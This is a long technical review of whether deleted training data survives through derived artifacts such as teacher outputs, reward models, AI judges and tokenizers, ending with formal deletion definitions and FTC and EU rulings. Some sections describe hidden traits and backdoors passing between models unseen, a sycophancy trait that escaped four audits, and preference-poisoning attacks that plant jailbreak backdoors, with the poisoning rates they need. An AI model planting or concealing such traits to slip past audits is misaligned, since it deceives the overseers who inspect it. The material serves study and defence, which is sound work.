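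These results show that LoRA isn't necessary for transfer, but they may overstate the risk in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer among students that still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest error on held-back lists. With that rule, students still picked up cat and dolphin preferences at low ranks, but they hardly picked up owl and dog preferences at any rank. Full fine-tuning also failed to transfer the French backdoor at any learning rate tested.

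Nief and colleagues' other criticism, that the trait depends on the system prompt, still stands. They trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt, a short text that introduces the model as Qwen. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues didn't address this dependence, because they tested students with the same system prompt as in training. An auditor who tests a model with a different system prompt may therefore miss the trait.

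### What can an inspector detect?

Reading number lists reveals little about a teacher's traits, but ordinary text may contain subtle clues. Draganov and colleagues gave everyday instructions to teachers with a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism, and used another model to remove any answer that hinted at the preference. Students still picked it up, even from a teacher in a different model family. Feng and colleagues later found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A newer model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of the answers with such words. Using it to filter a regenerated dataset cut the transfer roughly in half, so part of what looked like hidden transfer came from text that a better filter could catch.

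Automated methods can reveal more about hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search that uses the training data to reconstruct instructions reflecting the hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies hidden traits and prevents their transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. Removing the most influential examples is less reliable, because training on the least influential ones sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on randomly selected ones.

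An inspector who has the weights of both the student and its base model can find a trait by comparing them. Amjith and colleagues translated each student's weight changes into the vocabulary words those changes favored, and this identified the trait of nearly every student. The traits were simple, such as animals, colors and patterns, and each had an obvious word to look for.

Madl argues that which checks work depends on how the trait travels. In the digit networks, he could predict transfer before training the student by comparing its first update with the teacher's change in weights:

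coverage = cos(student's first update, teacher's change)

This separated strong from weak transfer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. But it requires the teacher's weights from before and after it acquired the trait, so a developer who has only the saved text can't calculate it.

For names and other single tokens, coverage wasn't a reliable warning, but an inspector could still scan the finished student for tokens with unusually high probability and edit their output rows. The hardest case was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Even when Madl excluded the words that signal agreement or correction from the training objective, the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. There was no single token to look for, and all four audits he tried missed the habit in two model families. Passing any one of these checks therefore doesn't show that a model has no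 inherited traits.

### Consequences for removed data

A common way of removing data could create the conditions that favor subliminal learning. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a dataset F and saves the model's answers for later training. To remove F, the developer returns to the checkpoint from before F and trains again on the remaining data, including the saved answers. Because the old and new models share a starting point, the new model might still pick up a preference or habit that the old one learned from F, even if the developer deletes every saved answer that mentions F.

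It is safer to generate new answers with a model that never trained on F. Training a student from another model family on the old answers should greatly weaken transfer through unrelated text, but the exceptions above show that it can still happen.

A transferred preference is very different from a recovered document. Specifying one favorite animal out of 30 takes at most 5 bits, while a page of text takes thousands even when compressed. The student model also has a concept of a cat before training starts, so the number lists only have to make that concept more prominent. They can't do the same for a deleted phone number, because the student has no existing representation of it to strengthen.

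None of these studies has shown a specific removed fact returning through unrelated outputs. The random-function experiment comes closest, because the student could not have already known the function. But the test used inputs that the teacher hadn't trained on either, so it shows that part of a general rule passed on, not that any of the teacher's 50,000 training examples did. Zhao and Zhong cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová in which distillation passed on information about memorized examples that the student had never seen. That work makes it more plausible that a removed fact could return, but it didn't test removal.

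The risk may be greater if the developer uses unlearning instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint. Unlearning can leave knowledge in the weights that doesn't show in the model's answers, as happened in the model with suppressed Korean. The student could already count letters, though poorly, and it improved a great deal from sampled text alone. Training on old outputs might strengthen the knowledge left after unlearning in the same way, but nobody in these studies tested this.

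A direct test would be to train one teacher on invented facts, such as the birth years of 1,000 fictional people, and a second teacher on different years for the same people. Each teacher would then write text that mentions no people or dates, and a separate group of students would train on each teacher's text. If the first teacher's students gave its years more often than the second teacher's students did, specific facts would have passed through unrelated text. Repeating the test with students that had learned and then unlearned the first set of years would show whether a teacher's old outputs can restore facts that had been removed.

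## What do reward models and AI judges pass to the models they train?

A model can also learn from another model's scores without training on any of its text. Developers use scores to teach qualities that are easier to recognize than to define, such as helpfulness or a clear style. The scores come from a reward model or from an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) pointed out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released or rigorously evaluated their reward models, although they examined the finished language models closely.

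### How a reward model works

A developer starts with a *base model*, a language model that has already trained on a large amount of text, and gives it an output that produces a single number. It then trains this model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, an answer y_w that a person or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected answer y_l. With r(x, y) for the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), training minimizes the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

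−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that y_w is preferred. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13.

In the next stage, another model π writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps π close to the model it started from, π_ref. The aim is to maximize the average of

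r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward therefore multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigns.

Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains π on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

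Removed data can affect the new model through the base model's pretraining text, the preference pairs, or the prompts the new model answers during training. For example, deleting a forum from the preference pairs doesn't change what the base model learned from that forum.

### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models each score every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of 263 words from a list that psychologists had validated. The list contains *agency* words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and *communion* words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

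Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring entries for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The base models already differed in this way. When Christian and colleagues gave the same questions to a small Llama and a small Gemma, the word probabilities showed the same pattern, even in the versions that had only been pretrained. They also used the log-ratio formula to estimate what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. The estimated reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared.

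They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data shrank the gap, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs.

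One pair of reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the term also preserved the base model's values. Without that term, the same number of preferences might close the gap.

Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training method, so these experiments show that a reward model depends on its base model, but they don't show which part of the pretraining text it depends on. To find that out, someone would have to remove one source from the text, pretrain the base model again and build a new reward model from it.

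### Biases from the preference data

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) attributed another bias mainly to the preference data. They put a short phrase such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer and checked whether the reward model preferred it to the same answer without the phrase. A Llama 2 reward model trained on votes from a Reddit legal-advice forum preferred the version with the phrase in 98.8% of cases. Adding the phrase only to the worse of two answers reduced the model's 79% accuracy by 18 percentage points.

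The base models started with different biases. Flan-T5-Large strongly favored "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B favored the reverse. After training on Reddit votes, the reward models consistently favored "I am a woman." and "I am black." over the alternatives. Reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers mostly preferred answers with no such phrase. The same base models therefore acquired different biases depending on the preference data. The biases may have converged partly because Kumar and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently, asking the base models to name the better answer but using the reward models' scores.

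The two studies can both be right. Votes on Reddit probably gave a fairly consistent signal about personal-sounding answers, while few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where the pairs give little guidance, a reward model relies on what its base model learned. A developer who deletes some preference pairs and retrains the reward model from the same base model would therefore remove the influence of those pairs but not the influence of the base model.

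Kumar and colleagues also reduced the prefix bias by training on three copies of each pair with random phrases added, with almost no loss of accuracy. This works for a bias the developer already knows about.

### Can preference labels carry a hidden trait?

Subliminal learning can also occur when the teacher only labels the student's own answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used Qwen 2.5 7B as both student and judge:

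1. The student, with no special instruction, writes five continuations of a number list.
2. The judge calculates each continuation's log-probability twice, once with an instruction to love an animal and once with a neutral instruction.
3. The continuation that gains most from the animal instruction becomes the preferred answer, and the one that gains least becomes the rejected answer.
4. One student trains on these pairs with DPO, and a second trains on the same pairs with the labels swapped.
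5. Both students answer multiple-choice questions about their favorite animal.

The table shows how often the first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped student did. Without transfer, the figure should be around 50%. The last two rows come from a more ordinary judge, which reads two answers and picks one.

| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares log-probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
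| Picks an answer, with the animal instruction | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Picks an answer, with the instruction and a bias already in its weights | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The log-probability judge passed on a preference for cats and lions but not for pandas. Its design is unusually favorable to transfer because subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything except the trait. When the judge only picked an answer, the results were inconsistent, and the instruction alone moved the students in the wrong direction for all three animals. Magistrali and colleagues call these results preliminary.

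They describe the channel as one bit per pair, since a label records only which of two answers won. But their log-probability judge also chose the two answers from five, so each prompt has 5 × 4 = 20 possible outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits. The 30,000 pairs used for DPO can therefore carry up to 130,000 bits, far more than it takes to specify a favorite animal.

### Can a judge's scores carry one?

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through scores during reinforcement learning. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method in which a student generates several answers to the same prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each group in their study had eight answers.

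The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it. Every run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favored a different animal, such as a tiger instead of an elephant. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the judge's favorite animal from the other effects of training.

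Kim and Choi ran 48 experiments, one for each combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two because too few lists followed the required format. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found a shift toward the judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%. In the other 29, they detected no shift with 8 to 28 pairs of runs, which doesn't rule one out.

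They explain the results with four stages, and a trait can get stuck at any of them:

1. *Emission*: the judge's animal affects its scores by more than the variation between judges with the same animal.
2. *Absorption*: the lists that gain from this effect are ones that also become more likely as the student's preference for the animal grows.
3. *Transfer*: the small pushes add up over 80 training steps.
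4. *Behavior*: the shift reaches the answers that the student actually gives.

For a single training step of size η, the change in the student's preference is roughly

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) · k(c)

where A(c) is the judge's score for list c relative to its group, and k(c) measures how much more likely the list becomes as the preference grows. With invented words, judges favored lists that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal instruction came with a slight bias toward larger or smaller values.

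To check that the scores caused the transfer, Kim and Choi repeated two of the experiments with each judge's score replaced by the average of the two judges' scores. The students still changed as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

The shifts were very small. A typical transfer score among the 17 established results was 0.035, which means that the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed between the twin students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between the animals, the other would favor its judge's animal by about 52 to 48. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve experiments, the students' choices shifted in only two, and even the clearer shift could easily be chance given the number of tests.

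Transfer also depended on the match between judge and student. When the judge came from the other model family, its scores still reflected its favorite animal in 45 of 46 experiments, but the preference affected the scores of different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of these experiments. They also detected none with larger judges, even those from the student's own family.

They repeated the test with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the students had shifted toward the judge's trait in four of twelve experiments and away from it in two. In the Qwen models, rudeness and harshness also affected the students' answers about themselves, but changed their implied choices by at most one percentage point.

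Both studies rely on a judge's log-probabilities. Many AI judges instead write out a grade or verdict, and the only test of such a judge here gave weak and inconsistent results.

### Do trained models recite preference data?

Preference pairs can contain private text, especially if they come from users' conversations. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) created 6,554 Python examples, some with invented file paths that looked personal, such as one containing a person's full name. They used the examples either to fine-tune a model directly or to train a reward model, which they then used to train another model by reinforcement learning. They counted an example as memorized if the model nearly reproduced it and a control model that had never trained on it did not.

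| Use of the examples | Ordinary examples memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training (Gemma 2B) | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses a different model and a method related to DPO. Its result still fits the mechanism, because direct preference training trains the model on the text of the preference pairs, while a reward model only gives a numerical score to text that the new model has already written.

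The reward model did pass on a much cruder pattern. Almost half the lines in the ordinary examples were comments, and all of these examples had positive labels. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, that model ended up answering every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python.

The risk from prompts is also small. The model memorized fewer than 0.5% of those used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes over the data. But it still reproduced 43% to 47% of the ordinary examples it had memorized before reinforcement learning.

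Comparing characters can miss near-copies. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu et al., 2025) prompted open models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and compared the output with published fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Matching by meaning found at least ten times as many near-copies as matching by characters. One generated arithmetic problem had the same question and solution as a training example but different incorrect answer choices, and it scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning and 0.70 for similarity of characters. Similar meaning can also be a coincidence, so the rates in the table can't be corrected by multiplying them by ten. Character matching still suits private file paths, where the exact characters matter.

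A model can also reveal preference data without reciting it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a membership test from the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), which measures how much training raised an answer's probability. For a whole pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. On pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test had an AUC of 0.93 against a Mistral model trained with DPO and 0.52, close to guessing, against one trained through a reward model. On film reviews, where the model only had to learn to prefer positive ones, the AUC was 0.56 even for the DPO model.

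These tests use only the finished model, and testing the reward model itself may reveal more. In the file-path experiment, reward models trained on the examples scored the positive ones clearly higher, while one that had not trained on them scored both groups about the same. Part of this difference comes from a general pattern, since the positive examples all had personal-looking paths. The result still shows that a reward model can retain information that never appears in the model it trains.

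### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can train a reward model to favor unwanted behavior by adding or relabeling preference pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned pairs were enough to make reward models favor answers that mentioned a chosen name. Replacing the name with a similar one cut the models' accuracy on the poisoned preferences by 24% on one dataset and 14% on another, so the models had learned the name and not just the topics around it.

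*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found that harmful behavior from poisoned preference data survived reinforcement learning and appeared in the finished chat model, but only if at least 5% of the data was poisoned. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1% to 5% for earlier attacks of several kinds. That is a lot of data for an outsider to control, although it may be realistic if the developer collects preferences from the public.

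If the developer later deletes the poisoned pairs but keeps the reward model, the reward model will still favor the planted behavior and could pass it on to the next model. Removed data could more plausibly affect a later model this way than through memorized text, because the behavior is simple and the reward model only has to recognize it.

### Could an old reward model undo a removal?

Suppose a developer removes a forum's text, trains a new model on the rest, and then trains it further with the old reward model. If the forum's members liked sarcasm, the reward model might score sarcastic answers 2 points higher than the alternatives. With β at 0.5, that multiplies the odds of a sarcastic answer by e^4, or about 55. If the new model was sarcastic 1% of the time before the further training, that share could rise to about 36%.

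A particular 50-token passage from the forum, however, has a probability of only 10^−50 if the new model gives each token a 10% chance, and multiplying that by 55 makes no practical difference. The new model will never write the passage, so the reward model will never score it. In theory, the reward model could move the new model toward the passage in small steps by scoring each closer attempt higher. But in the file-path experiment, the reward model strongly favored the paths and the trained model still reproduced none of them.

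Scores also can't hold much text. Kim and Choi found in two experiments that a trait passed equally well when they kept only the order of the eight scores. An ordering of eight answers holds at most log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 bits. Their runs used 32 groups of answers in each of 80 steps, so the orderings could hold at most about 39,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes. The judge's trait accounted for only a few percent of the variation in scores.

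As with a teacher's old outputs, the risk is greater if unlearning has left some of the removed knowledge in the weights. A reward then only has to bring that knowledge out, and even random rewards can sometimes do that. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the OLMo 2 model on the same answers to math problems with the same random rewards. The earlier version began at 2.5% accuracy and never got above 14%. The later one, which had started training on more carefully selected and task-focused data, began at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run. But its average gain was only 4.5 or 13.7 percentage points, depending on which version had written the answers.

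Researchers disagree about what random rewards bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen models' gains to memorized benchmark problems and reports no meaningful gain on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs of memorized test questions in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation.

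Under either explanation, reinforcement learning could restore a memorized answer or a general skill that unlearning had only suppressed. An old reward model that favors the removed material would push the model toward it more consistently than random rewards do. None of these studies tested this on an unlearned model.

Retraining the reward model on the remaining preference pairs takes little compute compared with pretraining, but a full rebuild also needs a base model that never trained on the removed data. The reference model π_ref can also pass on removed text, so it needs checking too. Pappu and colleagues tested a model that had memorized the personal-looking paths before reinforcement learning and reproduced them in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty for moving away from π_ref, but fell to 12.6% with a weak one. If a developer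 used the old model as π_ref for a new one, the penalty would pull the new model toward the old model's probabilities, including those for the removed text.

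## Does deleting data require deleting what was derived from it?

If a developer deletes a forum's posts but keeps the tokenizer and the reward model it built with them, whether it has deleted the forum's data depends on the definition of deletion. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions that cover everything a company stores, and US regulators have written their own definitions into legal orders.

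### History independence

A server stores its members' names in the order they joined: Ana, Ben, Cem, Dee. When Ben leaves, the server blanks his slot, but anyone who sees the list can still tell that somebody joined between Ana and Cem and later left. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) describes the same problem with files stored side by side, where the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size and sometimes its owner.

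A data structure is *history independent* if its memory shows only its current contents, not how they got there. An alphabetical list without gaps is one example, because a list of Ana, Cem and Dee looks the same whether or not Ben was ever on it.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual definitions of machine unlearning are versions of history independence, with the model in place of the memory and the remaining data in place of the current contents. Keeping a tokenizer or reward model violates history independence if the artifact would have been different without the deleted data. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as contents, so a developer could declare the tokenizer part of them, and keeping it would then not be a violation.

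### Leaving no trace

Garg and colleagues closed this gap by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a person gives a company data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, that person never contacts the company. The company is *deletion-compliant* if

(what the company stores, what everyone else has seen) in the real world ≈ the same pair in the ideal world

where ≈ means that the two pairs have the same or nearly the same probability distribution.

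The deletion test has to hold for every person who might use the system. A developer that never rebuilds its tokenizer therefore fails if any document could have changed the vocabulary, even though one ordinary document rarely does. Single documents did add entries to StarCoder2's tokenizer. A developer that never retrains its reward model fails the test if any document could have changed that model.

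The condition on what everyone else has seen is even stricter. If the developer published the tokenizer before the deletion, other people have already seen something that depends on the deleted data, and rebuilding the tokenizer afterwards doesn't help. Releasing a chat model trained with the old reward model causes the same problem. Differential privacy can solve this, because what others see then hardly depends on any one person's data.

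Under this definition a company can't pass data on to anyone either, since it couldn't delete the recipient's copy. Garg and colleagues offer a variant for companies that share data but forward deletion requests to the recipients. They also assume the company is honest, because a dishonest one could secretly keep a copy.

Even an honest company can't always tell which of its data was derived from data it has been asked to delete. Suppose a website uses a secret key to compute a pseudonym from each member's real name. A member opens a second account with that pseudonym as the name, then deletes the first account. The second account's name still encodes the member's real name, but the website has no way of knowing this. Garg and colleagues therefore consider only people who ask for everything they sent to be deleted.

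Godin and Lamontagne proposed a weaker requirement in 2021, under which a company may keep anything that someone could have reconstructed from what other people saw. The company could then keep a published tokenizer, because other people already have copies, but usually not a private reward model. This gives developers a perverse incentive to publish artifacts they want to keep. It would also let a public bulletin board keep any post a user asked it to delete, as long as others had read it.

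### Deletion as control

Deletion-compliance has the opposite problem of ruling out bulletin boards altogether, because posts are meant for other people to see. Cohen, Smith and colleagues therefore proposed *deletion as control*. A company may use a person's data freely until the person asks for deletion. After that, what it stores and does must not depend on the data, except through effects the data already had on other people. For example, if Bob reposted Alice's message, his copy stays when she deletes hers.

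To apply the definition, imagine rerunning the company's system without Alice but with exactly the same messages from everyone else. Let R_C be the random choices the system made in reality. The company complies if there is a way to pick alternative random choices R_C′ such that

R_C′ ≈ R_C, within the limits ε and δ used in differential privacy

state without Alice = actual state, with probability at least 1 − δ

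In other words, the company needs an innocent explanation for everything it still stores, and the explanation can't rely on wildly unlikely luck.

Byte-pair encoding makes no random choices, so if "zq" is in the vocabulary only because of the forum, training without the forum could not have produced the same tokenizer, and keeping it violates the definition. Training a reward model does involve random choices, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the choices needed to produce the same model without the forum would be typical, so keeping the reward model generally violates the definition too.

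If the developer used differential privacy, it can delete the data after training and ignore later deletion requests, but only as far as the privacy guarantee allows. A guarantee for single records wouldn't justify keeping an artifact after the removal of a whole forum.

The exception for other people matters more for distillation. A developer has to give up any answers it saved from its old teacher, but if a customer saved the same answers and later uploads them, the upload counts as the customer's message, and the developer may train on it. Deleted data could return to a new model this way without any violation.

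### Counting only what the system stores

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the retraining standard protects against an unrealistic attacker, one who has all the remaining data and can rerun the training. They instead define unlearning against an attacker who gets everything the system still stores, but nothing else.

Write I(D, F) for everything stored after the system has learned from D and deleted F. The system satisfies *system-aware unlearning* if D has a subset D′, fixed before anyone asks for a deletion, such that for every possible F

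I(D, F) ≈ I(D′ without F, nothing deleted)

Suppose a developer builds a tokenizer from a random 10,000 of a million pages and discards the rest. If someone asks for the deletion of a discarded page, the tokenizer can stay as it is. If the page is among the 10,000, the developer rebuilds the tokenizer from the other 9,999. This fails the retraining standard, because a rerun would draw a fresh sample of 10,000 from the 999,999 pages that remain. But Lu and colleagues prove that the smaller set reveals no more about the deleted data than the full remaining set does.

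Exact unlearning under the retraining standard can also, absurdly, require storing the entire dataset. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that this holds even for simple linear classifiers. Their own method for such classifiers needs to store much less, so less can leak.

The system-aware definition is stricter about artifacts than standard definitions, which compare only the unlearned model with a retrained one. It also covers whatever else the system keeps, including the tokenizer, the reward model and any saved teacher outputs. Keeping an old tokenizer that depends on the deleted pages therefore violates the system-aware definition. But the definition relaxes little for a developer that keeps all its training text, because D′ must then be the whole of D.

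### When rebuilding exposes other people

Rebuilding without the deleted data can expose people whose data remains, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. The discussion so far has assumed that rebuilding this way is safe.

Suppose five people report the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a website publishes the median, 30. Alice, who reported 50, then deletes her record. With an even number of values, the website publishes the lower of the two middle ones, which is now 20, so Alice's deletion has revealed another person's value.

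The exact median is a leaky thing to publish anyway, so Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give a second example in which a single release can be private. A database publishes, with some random noise, how many different numbers occur a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has planted many copies of every number, always a multiple of 3, and wants to know whether 7 is among the other people's records. The attack works like this:

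1. Delete two of the planted 7s. The remaining ones now leave a remainder of 1.
2. Look at the new total. The number 7 adds to it only if someone else's record is also a 7.
3. Delete one more planted 7, which restores the multiple of 3, and move on.

The noise hides the answer for any single number, so the attacker asks about large groups of numbers and combines the results. On a specially designed task, an attacker with very few planted records can provably recover almost the entire dataset from any system that faithfully retrains after each deletion.

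These tasks are contrived, but rebuilt artifacts can leak in the same way. In the toy corpus used earlier to explain byte-pair encoding, removing the forum replaces "zq" with "this" in the vocabulary. Anyone with both versions learns what the developer deleted and which string ranked next in the remaining text. Rebuilding once for many deletions, instead of after each one, gives an observer fewer versions to compare.

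Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition under which deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the original release and the deleted values already showed. A developer that never changes its tokenizer easily meets this definition. Because it protects only the people whose records remain, it can supplement other definitions of deletion but not replace them.

### What US orders have required

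The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete products of data they had obtained or used improperly. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for the company, from 2021, set three separate duties:

- within 30 days, delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
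- within 90 days, delete the *face embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from faces, of users who had not consented to them
- within 90 days, delete all "Affected Work Product"

The order defines the last term as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from the app's users. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. It could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and why.

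The FTC had used broader language in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook users through an app. The *Final Order* covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations," that came wholly or partly from that data. It also barred the company from benefiting from such information and required it to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. Cambridge Analytica didn't oppose the FTC's motion, so nobody argued for a narrower reading.

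In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the images and "any algorithms or other products" developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same. Law360 reported that the requirement covered "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the images.

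### Which artifacts do these words cover?

None of this language mentions tokenizers or pruning masks. The table applies each wording to artifacts built from data that a company must delete. The answers are interpretations of the text, not legal rulings.

| Artifact | Everalbum: "models or algorithms" | Cambridge Analytica: "information or work product" | Rite Aid: "data, models, or algorithms" |
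|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Probably, as a procedure computed from the data | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning mask | Uncertain by itself, but covered as part of a pruned model | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperparameter setting | Uncertain, since a number is hardly an algorithm | Probably | Probably |
| Quality classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of documents a filter selected | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Saved teacher outputs | Uncertain, since they are data | Yes | Yes |
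| Reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Everalbum order gives a reason to doubt that "models or algorithms" includes derived data. It defines face embeddings separately and has a separate requirement to delete them, which would have been unnecessary if "models or algorithms" already covered them. A company could argue that saved teacher outputs are also data, so an order to delete models or algorithms doesn't require deleting them.

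It is also unclear whether the wording covers indirect uses of the deleted data. A developer that trains a new model on clean data with an old tokenizer has used the tokenizer to develop the model, but it is debatable whether it has used the deleted data. The same question arises for a student model trained on an old teacher's answers. The Cambridge Analytica order is clearer here, because such a student is a benefit from information that originated in the data.

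The Everalbum wording matches the actual risks poorly. Trial runs are part of developing a model, so a literal reader could say that a developer who tuned a hyperparameter such as the learning rate on the forum's posts had used them "in part" to develop the final model. The developer would then have to destroy the model because of the few bits of information that the learning rate carries. Yet the same wording might not cover saved teacher outputs, which can pass on the answers to a whole test.

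### The FTC's retreat from deletion

On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement prohibits the companies from misrepresenting their data practices but doesn't require anyone to delete data or models.

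This seems to reflect a change of policy. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures," according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). He added that all options remained open but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The article also reports that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the OkCupid order is the agency's first privacy action of this type under Chair Andrew Ferguson and omits the compliance programs common in earlier orders.

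The FTC still orders deletion in some cases. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the records of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). Deleting surplus records limits the harm from another breach, whereas deleting models takes away what a company gained from the data. The FTC has also set aside an earlier AI order, against the AI writing tool Rytr, partly because the order would unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). That case was about how customers might misuse the tool, not about deletion.

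Clarifai, which makes face recognition software and received OkCupid's photos, says it deleted them anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Nine days later, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, less formally, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had never shared the data with third parties. Reuters reported both statements, and the only evidence for either deletion is Clarifai's word.

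The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere in some form, for example through licensing or derived models. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so it had almost twelve years to use them. Its reported statements cover photos and models but don't mention face embeddings, filters, tuned settings or labels that those models may have produced for later models.

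### European law

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have a company erase "personal data concerning him or her." Under Article 7, people can withdraw their consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Garg and colleagues take this to suggest that a company may keep the results of that processing, but they also point out that a result can contain most of the original data. California's privacy law has a similar gap, since its right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person.

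The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a company has to show that the chance of anyone extracting people's data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use. Where personal data remain, regulators can order the company to erase the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate.

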